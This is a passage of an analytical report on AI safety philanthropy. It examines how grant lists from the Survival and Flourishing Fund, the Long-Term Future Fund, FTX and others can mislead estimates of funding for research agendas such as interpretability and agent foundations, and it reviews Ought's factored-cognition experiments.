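| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
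| Eisenstat Research Program | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 |
| AFFINE | $37,000 | $166,000 |
| Total | $130,000 | $1,799,000 |

Moskovitz provided 46% of the money in the whole main round ($29.0 million of $63.1 million), so agent foundations depended on him about twice as much as the average award did. He had become the topic's largest supporter in this round, but a reader who saw only Open Philanthropy's list would think that its main donor had stopped funding the topic for good.

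Tallinn's awards to the narrow list fell by 92%, from $1,667,000 to $130,000. The table doesn't show how the fund divided each award between the two donors, so the drop may not mean that he lost interest. He may have contributed little to Dovetail because he rated it low or because Moskovitz was already giving it nearly all the money it could use. The two columns added together are a better measure of funding for the topic. Interpreting either column as one donor's opinions requires knowing how the donors coordinated.

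One funder's grants can depend on another's even when they run separate programmes. In the comments on a 2024 Open Philanthropy review, an anonymous applicant described asking Open Philanthropy for money in late 2022 or early 2023. While the request was under discussion, the applicant received a $200,000 advance from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then approved the lower of two budgets, minus that $200,000. The advance in effect replaced $200,000 of Open Philanthropy's money, so Open Philanthropy's list of grants would show that much less than it had been willing to pay.

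Another researcher had a similar experience and thought it reasonable, because the grant covered a fixed salary and he had no use for more. Habryka, who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, suggested a compromise. If one funder thinks a group should have $400,000 and another thinks $200,000, each pays half of its own figure and the group gets $300,000. Each funder's grant list would then show half of what that funder thought the group should have. These cases did not concern agent foundations, so they show only that such adjustments happen.

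Moskovitz's largest award in the 2026 round was $3,011,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure. Two years earlier, Habryka had said that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone. Moskovitz's withdrawal from the rationality community was therefore less complete, or less lasting, than his own comments in 2024 suggested. He may have been more comfortable sharing responsibility with another donor and the fund's recommenders, which would fit his earlier wish for more funders. But he does not seem to have explained the change publicly.

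Moskovitz also gave directly to MIRI, which in June 2026 announced a $10 million donation from him and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with MIRI's fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI. The gift is not in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, which lists MIRI in 2026 only as the receiving charity for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat programme. MIRI now does little technical research, but someone who coded the gift by MIRI's old reputation would add $10 million to agent foundations, more than five times the narrow list's total for the year.

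## Small grants to individuals: the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund had already funded some of the agent foundations researchers on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. It gave John Wentworth $35,000 in 2021, $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in January 2024. In April 2023 it gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for half of her pay over two years, and MIRI covered the other half.

EA Funds reports that the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. That averages about $43,000 per grant, roughly a fortieth of Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant.

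Small grants might show new topics early because a funder risks little on a six-month stipend and so can back an idea that has no results yet. Anyone could apply to the fund, and from mid-2021 they could do so at any time, according to *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Applicants wrote most of the one-line grant purposes themselves, and these often name the research. For example, a $30,000 grant in the *Long-Term Future Fund*'s November 2019 round was for "Independent research on agent foundations".

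### One early sign and one late one

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants gave an early sign of interest in singular learning theory, the mathematics that Timaeus applies to neural networks. The fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists $8,000 in February 2023 for blog posts explaining the theory. In their report on the following year, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list $40,000 for research in October 2023, $17,500 for another project in March 2024 and $100,000 for Timaeus's salaries in April 2024. Open Philanthropy granted Timaeus $1,557,000 in 2025, so a reader of the smaller fund's list could have noticed the topic about two years earlier.

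That example is easy to pick in hindsight. The same list includes a $36,000 grant for designing a "longtermist industrial conglomerate". A fair test would follow every topic in the 2022 rows and count those that larger funders later took up.

Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can interpret, appeared in the list much later than the people who worked on them. The fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 in January 2022 to build language-model tools and another $40,000 that September to study how training shapes a model's values. In October 2022 it gave Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 for research on hidden messages between models. Smith and Cunningham then worked together on sparse autoencoders, but the method appears in their purpose lines only from October 2023, when the work was well under way. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, considered this research,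 along with similar work at the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable.

### Counting grants and counting dollars

The table below codes grants by their purpose lines alone. A grant counts as interpretability if the line describes studying a model's internal workings, whether or not it uses the word. It counts as agent foundations if the line describes a mathematical or conceptual theory of agents, their goals or the concepts they use. A grant counts toward only one agenda, at its full amount, and general support counts toward neither. No second person checked the coding, so a difference of one or two grants means little.

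The 2019 row combines two Long-Term Future Fund reports, *April 2019* (2019) and *August 2019* (2019). The last row includes 11 grants dated April 2024, although its source report nominally ends in March.

| Period | All listed grants | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and August 2019 | 34; $1.29 million | None | 2 (5.9%); $60,000 (4.6%) |
| May 2021 | 27; $1.65 million | None | 1 (3.7%); $35,000 (2.1%) |
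| January 2022 to April 2023 | 261; $10.03 million | 21 (8%); $1.43 million (14%) | 13 (5.0%); $510,000 (5.1%) |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 128; $4.95 million | 40 (31%); $1.88 million (38%) | 3 (2.3%); $255,000 (5.2%) |

Between the last two periods, agent foundations' share of grants fell by more than half, while its share of the money stayed the same. The share of the money held steady because of Wentworth, whose $200,000 makes up 78% of the later total (200 ÷ 255, in thousands of dollars). If his grants are excluded from both periods, the share of the money also falls, from 3.4% (330 ÷ 9,849) to 1.2% (55 ÷ 4,749). The fund kept paying one established researcher, but fewer other people got money for the topic.

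Interpretability's share of grants almost quadrupled, but its share of the money grew only 2.7-fold because the average interpretability grant shrank from about $68,000 (1.43 million ÷ 21) to $47,000 (1.88 million ÷ 40).

The number of grants is a better guide to how many people are entering a topic, while the dollar total is a better guide to how much work they can do. But the dollar total also depends on wages. When setting a grant, the fund's managers commonly started from about 70% of what the person could earn in industry, so a machine-learning engineer would get more than a philosopher for the same months of work, even if the managers thought equally well of both projects.

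Counting grants can also understate the weight of a large one. In the May 2021 list, EA Funds reports $250,000 to Amon Elders for a PhD focused on AI safety, which is one grant in 27 but 15% of the money (250 ÷ 1,651). The purpose line doesn't specify a research agenda. The longer write-up mentions an interest in robustness, but coding the grant as robustness would make that look like a leading topic that spring based on one student's tentative plan.

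Searching the purpose lines for a word instead of reading them would exaggerate the growth in interpretability. "Interpret" appears in 12 of the 21 interpretability grants in the earlier period and 29 of the 40 in the later one, probably because the later descriptions are longer. In February 2023, for example, Joseph Bloom's purpose line contained the phrase "circuits in decision transformers". Four months later, the line for a colleague joining the same project contained the word "interpretability". Measured by this search, the topic's share of grants would rise almost fivefold, from 4.6% (12 ÷ 261) to 23% (29 ÷ 128).

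The 2019 figures change even more if a coder reads the write-ups. Four further grants, totaling $110,000, were described there as "deconfusion research" (work to clear up basic concepts), and MIRI researchers were to assess the results. Adding those and a $50,000 unrestricted grant to MIRI raises agent foundations from 4.6% to 17% of the money ($220,000 of $1,291,000). Most grants in later reports have no write-up, so using write-ups only for 2019 would make the share appear to fall steeply because of a difference in paperwork. Even with the same evidence for every year, the 2019 total would depend heavily on one manager, Alex Zhu, who wrote up all four deconfusion grants.

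### Who applied and what the fund could afford

The fund could choose only among the people who applied. A topic's share of its grants is the product of two things:

share of grants = share of applications × (topic's acceptance rate ÷ overall acceptance rate)

The payout reports don't break down applications by topic, so a reader can't tell whether interpretability grew because the managers preferred it or because more people proposed it. Some evidence suggests that applications mattered. The fund gave the MATS training programme $316,000 in June 2022, and 16 of the 128 grants in the last period were for projects connected with MATS. Neel Nanda appears in three interpretability grants, as a mentor or as the author of a list of open problems. A popular mentor can therefore produce a cluster of similar grants without any change in the funder's views.

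Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote in 2019 that he mostly had to choose among the people who applied, and that he often had ideas for projects he would rather have funded. He recommended a grant for fiction about existential risk partly because only one person had applied to do that kind of work. In a comment on the 2024 report, someone from the fund similarly wrote that it made few policy grants because not many people applied for them.

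A grant does not necessarily mean that the manager liked the topic, either. Habryka recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner's work on interpretability and on how training shapes values, although he strongly disagreed with the general direction of Turner's research. He did so because the work was good and its results had shown him to be partly wrong. The award makes up 15% of the interpretability money in its period ($220,000 of $1.429 million).

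Acceptance rates fell steeply as money became scarcer:

| Period | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Accepted, including desk rejections |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2021 | 54% | Not reported |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, when money for such projects shrank. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. By mid-2023 the fund was also holding back about the weakest 40% of the applications that met the new standard. If beginners' projects in one agenda tended to score near the cutoff, that agenda would lose grants even though the managers rated it the same as before.

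Zhang and colleagues later announced that the fund had somewhat raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the step-by-step mechanisms inside a model, because other funders and employers now supported it. If interpretability's share of the fund's grants falls after early 2024, the most likely reason is that the topic had gained support elsewhere. A funder that looks for neglected work will tend to fund a topic less as others take it up.

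### Grants missing from the reports

The report for January 2022 to April 2023 leaves out 52 grants worth $1.41 million. These are probably not a random sample, so some topics probably lose a larger fraction of their grants than others. The person from the fund who explained the shortage of policy grants added that the fund's association with effective altruism made such grants hard to publicise. Zhang suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity simply because having their funding source made public can be a nuisance.

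The rate of omission also changed. Public reports became optional in 2021, and *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) mentions only two requests to be left out among 34 grantees, or 6%. The rate was 16% in the next period (52 ÷ 327) and 9% in the one after (13 ÷ 141). If policy made up 20% of grants in two periods, and the only grantees to opt out were half the policy grantees in the second, policy's share of the published list would fall from 20% to 11% (10 ÷ 90) without any change in the fund's grantmaking.

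The missing grants cannot account for the whole rise in interpretability. In the worst case, all 52 missing grants in the earlier period were for interpretability and none of the 13 in the later period were. Even then, interpretability's share of grants would rise from 23% ((21 + 52) ÷ (261 + 52)) to 28% (40 ÷ (128 + 13)), and its share of the money from 25% ((1.43 + 1.41) ÷ (10.03 + 1.41)) to 34% (1.88 ÷ (4.95 + 0.53)).

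Agent foundations' share of grants may not have fallen. It was at least 4% (13 ÷ 313) in the earlier period and could be between 2% (3 ÷ 141) and 11% (16 ÷ 141) in the later one.

Neither calculation allows for lines too vague to code, such as the $96,000 that Garrett Baker received in 2022 "to work on alignment research".

Anonymous grants are less of a problem because the reports still list their purpose and amount. The largest interpretability grant in the last period, $275,000 for a research platform, went to an unnamed recipient. A coder can classify the grant but can't look up its results. If the recipient had asked to be left out of the reports, interpretability's share of the published money would have been 34% ($1.60 million of $4.67 million) instead of 38%.

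The reports also include some money that the fund didn't spend. In 2021 it listed $10,000 for Dan Hendrycks to run a competition to measure wellbeing, but he later turned the grant down. It also approved $572,000 for a forecasting tournament but paid only $200,000, because another donor covered the rest.

### What an early group of grants produced

Purpose lines describe what grantees planned to do, but Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at what happened to 28 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere set aside five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23 against what one might have expected. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

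| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Here too, the success rate depends on whether one counts grants or dollars. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, but they received 41% of the money ($325,750 of $803,650). If all six unclear cases were successes, the figures would be 74% of grants and 76% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that expects a few big successes to make up for many failures. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better.

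The evaluation was deliberately quick. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each person and consulted few other people, so the ratings favour people who publish online. When Sempere followed up on some grantees with little public information, he found that a few had unpublished or hard-to-find work.

Most of the individual ratings are private, to spare people a public verdict based on thin evidence. Sempere published two as examples. Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, did better than expected, with average views rising from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere judged that a community centre in Moscow did as well as expected, but relied heavily on the organiser's account. Without the other ratings, outsiders cannot check whether some research agendas did better than others.

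### The closure and the new fund

The Long-Term Future Fund published no payout report for any period after spring 2024, but it kept making grants. It invited applications for a round in early 2025, as a trial return to fixed deadlines, and EA Funds' database includes grants from that year. A reader can therefore still count rows for 2024 and 2025. The checks above are no longer possible, because they need the numbers of applications and of grantees who opted out, which were in the reports. The fund also published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list of cases it had narrowly accepted or rejected, but it fictionalised them, so they can't be used for counting.

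EA Funds announced in August 2026 that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing. Caleb Parikh, who had led it, gives his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He writes that other funders were now making many small grants in AI safety, and that the fund's managers thought they had more valuable things to do. He also preferred not to keep working within the legal and operational limits of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy had been the most difficult, and he had found himself choosing which grants to consider with those limits in mind. The mix of topics in the fund's later years may partly reflect which grants were easy to administer.

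The old fund has two successors. Its managers were to decide where up to three-quarters of its remaining money went, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme run by Habryka that uses the S-process. The rest was to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. Most pending applications moved to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them. The old managers' judgment therefore continues at Lightcone Commons, while EA Funds' database continues with the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can, which assesses charity evaluators, decided that it could not apply its assessment of the old fund to the Transformative AI Fund, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

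The new fund's scope is narrower. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* excludes biosecurity and nuclear risk except where they involve AI, and lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds plans quarterly reports with totals by cause and grant size. These totals would include grants too sensitive to list individually, which would fix part of the omission problem. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026, but none appears to be public as of early December.

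Anyone joining the two series should first remove the old grants that the new fund would not consider. In the last period, 12 grants for biosecurity, recovery from disasters and rationality groups or methods totaled about $407,000. Leaving them out raises interpretability's share of the money from 38% to 41% ($1.88 million of $4.54 million), so a rise of that size after 2026 could come from the change in scope alone. The old data also contains a few awards larger than the new fund is likely to make, such as $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the shares are worth calculating with and without them.

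The same coding rule should then cover both series, with a visible break in 2026. Statisticians often join two series by scaling one to match the other over a period when both exist, but the old fund stopped before the new one started. Lightcone Commons may offer a partial substitute for this overlap. If it publishes which grants the old managers chose, a reader could compare the topics of those grants with the topics of the new team's grants from the same months. The applicants would differ, so the comparison could not isolate the new team's effect, but it would show whether a jump at the break also appears among grants that the old managers picked.

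## Changes in total money: the FTX collapse of 2022 and the growth of 2026

A research agenda can also lose funding because a donor goes bankrupt. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund was a major cause of a funding shortage in 2022. Bergal and colleagues reported that this shortage led the Long-Term Future Fund to raise its standards at the end of that year.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It reported making 262 grants and investments by June, worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of that, $20 million went to AI in 76 grants. More than 100 people had budgets to make grants on the fund's behalf, and they chose 60 of the 76 AI grants.

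By September the fund had committed more than $160 million. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and the fund's team resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour its commitments. Many grantees never received their money, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later reclaimed some of what others had received. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* puts the unpaid grants at about $160 million, but that is roughly everything the fund had committed by September, so the true figure is probably lower.

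The fund's public list was incomplete even before the collapse. In late July it had 112 rows worth $91.3 million, which was 43% of the 262 grants and 69% of the $132 million that the fund had reported a month earlier. The website later went offline. Trace, a database of AI safety grants run by the donation platform Manifund (2026), takes the fund's rows from an archived copy.

Judging by the purpose lines, about $12.4 million of the listed money was for AI. The largest of these grants was $5 million for Ought, a research group. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, was to get $1.5 million for alignment theory, and a separate grant of $200,000 was to pay a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy. None of the 112 rows mentions interpretability.

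The collapse could therefore change each topic's share of the field's money without anyone changing their mind about which topics to fund. The table below shows the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, with and without the FTX fund's listed AI grants added.

| Topic | Both funds | Long-Term Future Fund alone |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6.4% (1.43 ÷ 22.4) | 14% (1.43 ÷ 10.0) |
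| Agent foundations and similar theory | 9.9% (2.21 ÷ 22.4) | 5.1% (0.51 ÷ 10.0) |

Interpretability's share more than doubles and theory's share halves, even though the Long-Term Future Fund's grants are the same in both columns. The real effect may have been smaller, because the FTX fund's unlisted grants could have included interpretability work. A reader can avoid this problem by calculating topic shares for each funder separately.

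Not all other funders cut back after the collapse. Open Philanthropy's technical grants other than evaluations fell by 30% in 2023, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving grew. Yearly totals from the fund's website, reported in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), imply that it gave $33 million in 2023, compared with about $43 million in all years up to 2022 (216 − 33 − 41 − 35 − 64).

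A grant made after the collapse may also replace lost money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Kosoy $100,000 in April 2023, five months after the bankruptcy of FTX, which had promised twice as much for the same agenda. Someone who read only the Long-Term Future Fund's list could take the grant as a sign of growing interest in her theory. It isn't clear from the list whether the FTX money ever arrived, so replacement is only a possible explanation.

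### Separating the budget from the share

The money a topic receives from a funder is the topic's share multiplied by the funder's total budget. A change between two years therefore has two parts:

change in topic money = (average share × change in budget) + (average budget × change in share)

The first part is the effect of the funder having more or less to give, and the second measures a shift between topics. Each average is the mean of the two years, so the two parts add up exactly.

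The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds are two examples, with amounts in millions of dollars. The 2024 figure for AI as a whole comes from Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which compiles the funders' data, and the 2025 figure comes from JuanGarcia's *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The agent foundations figures are totals for the narrow list of groups, which excludes MIRI.

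| | AI, 2024 to 2025 | Agent foundations, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic money | 13.2 to 29.4 | 1.667 to 1.929 |
| Whole round | 19.86 to 34.33 | 34.33 to 63.13 |
| Share | 66.5% to 85.6% | 4.86% to 3.06% |
| Effect of the budget | +11.0 | +1.14 |
| Effect of the share | +5.2 | −0.88 |
| Total change | +16.2 | +0.26 |

For agent foundations, the budget effect is $1.14 million (an average share of 3.96% times budget growth of $28.80 million), and the share effect is −$0.88 million (a fall in share of 1.80 percentage points times an average budget of $48.73 million). The topic gained money only because the round was much larger. At the 2025 round size, the 2026 share would have brought these groups about $1.05 million (0.0306 × 34.33), more than a third less than in 2025.

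Using the first year's share and budget instead of averages leaves a remainder equal to the change in share times the change in budget. For agent foundations, this remainder is −$0.52 million, twice the size of the total change, so leaving it out would badly misstate the change.

About two-thirds of AI's gain came from the larger budget (11.0 ÷ 16.2). The remaining third, an apparent shift towards AI, is less certain because two people coded the two years by different rules. Some of that shift may come from JuanGarcia's broader definition.

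Even with consistent coding, the share can change for reasons unrelated to the topic. The fund recommended a grant to John Wentworth in 2026 but withdrew it in October, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable. Wentworth had already received an advance, but the database no longer has a row for him for that year. If the award had matched his $258,000 from 2025, agent foundations' share would still have fallen, but to 3.5% (2.187 ÷ 63.39) instead of 3.1%.

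Large groups can use more money than small ones, so they will tend to receive more of the increase when a budget nearly doubles, even if the fund's recommenders think as highly of theory as before.

### The growth of 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a July survey of funders, found that giving was growing steeply. Coefficient Giving expected to give $1 billion in 2026, up from $400 million in 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation formerly called Polaris Ventures, planned to give up to $100 million.

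The survey also estimated that Longview Philanthropy had already tripled its giving. A running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That $177 million increase is about three times the $60 million that Longview directed in 2025. The estimate is uncertain because the total can also rise when someone adds older grants. Manifund has since lowered its forecast for Longview's year from $350 million to $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has taken down.

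In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote only that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants, although the July survey describes $130 million as announced. The money was for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Of these, only model safety clearly includes alignment. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

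Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. It attributes the growth to rapid AI progress, larger grants, faster approvals and the prospect of more donors. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. These reasons apply across research agendas, so most of an agenda's extra money in 2026 could be due to the larger total budget.

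The table uses Manifund's November figures, in millions of dollars. The last column includes only 2026 grants whose individual amounts are public. Partial disclosures without a usable total count as zero.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | In public rows for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 286.9 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No full list |
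| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No full list |
| Astralis Foundation | Not reported | 100 | No full list |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 63.1 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | None yet |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Only grants made through Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | None yet |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 9.2 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not reported | 10 | No full list |
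| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 1.2 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 367 |

The public lists cover about 20% of the money expected for 2026 (367 ÷ 1,852). The rows were complete to October or November at best, so comparing them with ten months of giving is fairer and raises coverage to 24% (367 ÷ 1,543). For 2025, the same funders' lists cover about 80% (451 ÷ 566). This somewhat overstates coverage, because Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 is itself the sum of its published grants.

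Much of the drop in coverage should be temporary. If Coefficient Giving eventually lists the whole $1 billion and the smaller public lists catch up, coverage will rise to 59% (1,087 ÷ 1,852), or 61% if Lightcone Commons also publishes its $45 million. The remaining gap comes from the growth of funders without full lists. All these figures are rough because some money appears under two funders and some totals include causes other than AI safety.

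Government programmes add to the unlisted money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that 60 of more than 800 applicants had won grants. It links to a list of the winners but gives no individual amounts. Counting the whole programme in 2026, and assuming no overlap with other funding, would lower coverage only from 19.8% to 19.4% (367 ÷ 1,887, at $1.30 to the pound). In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering awards of about $1.5 million for university research on subjects including interpretability and control.

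Some other lists include the topic of each grant but not its amount. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, including one by Apollo Research on detecting scheming. A reader can count the projects on each topic but can't calculate each topic's share of the money.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to let many donors fund projects together. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and donors rank the evaluators, the projects or both. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

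This rule makes one donor's records depend on the size of the other donors' budgets. Suppose two donors with budgets of $10 million and $5 million both want a theory group to receive $300,000 in total. The first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000. If the second donor's budget grows to $10 million, each pays $150,000. The first donor's funding for theory falls by 25%, although the group receives the same amount and neither donor's opinion has changed.

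For the first round, Lightcone Commons tentatively listed $10 million from Jaan Tallinn if others matched it, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund were to give about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 combined. These amounts add up to roughly $24 million, but by 1 November the expected total was about $45 million.

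Applications closed on 23 August, and the organisers planned to announce results around 23 October. By 1 November they had published neither the grants nor their total, though at least one recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had announced an award of $275,000. Public lists at that point therefore omitted almost the entire round, including money that the Long-Term Future Fund would once have reported in its own list.

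If the rows do appear, counting both a project's quick grant and its full award would count some money twice. Some people can make quick grants before a round ends, and the first money the round allocates to the same project repays the quick grant.

### How missing grants can look like a falling topic

If a topic received 5% of all the money in both 2025 and 2026, its funding would have grown from $28 million to $93 million, based on the totals in the table. If the public lists covered 80% of that funding in 2025 and 20% in 2026, they would include $22.6 million and then $18.5 million. The topic's funding would appear to have fallen by 18% when it had actually more than tripled.

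Topic shares avoid this error only if coverage falls equally for every topic:

listed share = true share × (coverage of the topic ÷ coverage of all grants)

If the lists covered 20% of all grants but only 10% of the topic's grants, a true share of 5% would appear as 2.5%.

Coverage probably differs by topic. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that reports on its private funds go only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects. Research on AI consciousness is especially likely to be missing from the main lists, because Open Philanthropy's donors stepped back from it in 2024 while Longview and Macroscopic funded it. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $7,200 grant through Manifund in October 2023 that let Rob Long research the subject for five weeks. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders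 that include Longview and Macroscopic. Someone who looked only at the public grant records could conclude that this work ended after a small experiment, when it was in fact growing.

Coefficient Giving's list has the same problem on a larger scale. By 1 November it still lacked the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. These missing awards total more than $240 million, compared with $286.9 million in awards the funder had listed for 2026. All three support technical work, so a coder using the list would greatly underestimate technical work's share of funding. Totals for earlier years can also change. The listed 2025 total for one of the funder's two relevant funds was $97.0 million in September 2026 and $85.0 million two weeks later.

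Grant databases may also miss investments. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies and by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Money for a safety company could therefore appear in the records as a gift to a malaria charity, or not appear at all.

At least one analyst has mistaken missing grants for a real decline. Jacco (2025) combined several databases in *Historical EA funding data* and concluded that grants across effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022. A commenter then noted that Open Philanthropy's database might lack up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Jacco added estimates for unpublished grants and data from more funders, and withdrew the conclusion. These additions made the recent totals more complete, but earlier years had no such additions, so comparing the two could easily overstate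 growth.

A safer way to measure a trend is to compare the same funders in both years, using lists downloaded after the same delay. For example, Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants as listed in November 2026 should be compared with its 2025 grants as listed in November 2025, not with the fuller 2025 list available now. This method requires old copies of the lists and leaves out new funders.

According to *Announcing Trace*, Trace covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants, and marks its estimates of unreported money. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund accounts for $47 million, but itemises only 9% of that. Such estimates can improve the budget figure in the decomposition above, but the other 91% can't be coded by topic because it isn't itemised.

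## Funding and output: Ought's factored cognition and interpretability

Even a complete list of grants would show only what funders paid, and readers usually care more about the research. Grant totals can overstate or understate how much research was done on a topic. Most of the recorded money for Ought, the main group testing factored cognition, arrived after its experiments had ended. Interpretability research grew largely on company budgets, which appear in no grant list.

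### The grants to Ought

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded the nonprofit Ought to find out whether machine learning could help people think. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* describes the first grant as support for research on deliberation and "amplification", or combining the work of people and models to answer questions too hard for one person. Open Philanthropy thought the subject was important and neglected, and it trusted the judgment of Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who was excited by Ought's plan. It expected Ought to produce online posts rather than many academic papers.

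| Award | Funder | Amount | Research described | Ought's work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | Deliberation and amplification | Prototypes and early experiments |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years | "Factored condition" | Last experiments |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | None | Last experiments |
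| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | Factored cognition | Experiments just finished |
| Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $542,000 | None | Elicit, a software product |
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $358,000 | None | Elicit |

All six grants were for general support. The page for the 2019 grant misprints "factored cognition" as "factored condition", so a search for the correct phrase would miss $1 million, or 32% of the $3,118,333 Open Philanthropy gave Ought.

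As with MIRI's 2020 grant, the amount listed in Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* is smaller than the amount Open Philanthropy lists. Good Ventures lists $1,333,333, and the $260,000 difference matches the share that Ought credits to a partnership with Ben Delo and a group called Effective Giving.

The lists also omit some large private gifts. Ought announced $3.8 million of new donations, including $900,000 from Christiano personally and $150,000 directly from Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $2,693,333, so their lists omit 29% of the total (1 − 2,693,333 ÷ 3,783,892). Christiano's gift and Open Philanthropy's grants are not independent signs of interest in the topic, because Open Philanthropy based its case for supporting Ought partly on his opinion.

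### What the experiments found

Over two months in late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions in which 7 to 10 people, from organizations such as OpenAI and MIRI, split questions into smaller ones. Ought (2018) called these sessions exploratory and did not expect them to provide much evidence for or against factored cognition. By October 2019 it had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. It had also changed the task from answering questions in pieces to checking an expert's argument in pieces.

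Ought (2020) describes the last experiment, in which an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine them. Each judge then rated a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. If the judges' combined rating for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

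Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the best settings for combining the ratings classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%), accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and two other settings classified 59% and 55% correctly. Calling every claim false would have been correct for 51% (25 of 49).

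Some of the failures came from splitting claims into subclaims. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. Each subclaim looked reasonable, but none showed that the reviewer cared about the politics. The reviewer had instead admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so they couldn't point out that evidence was missing.

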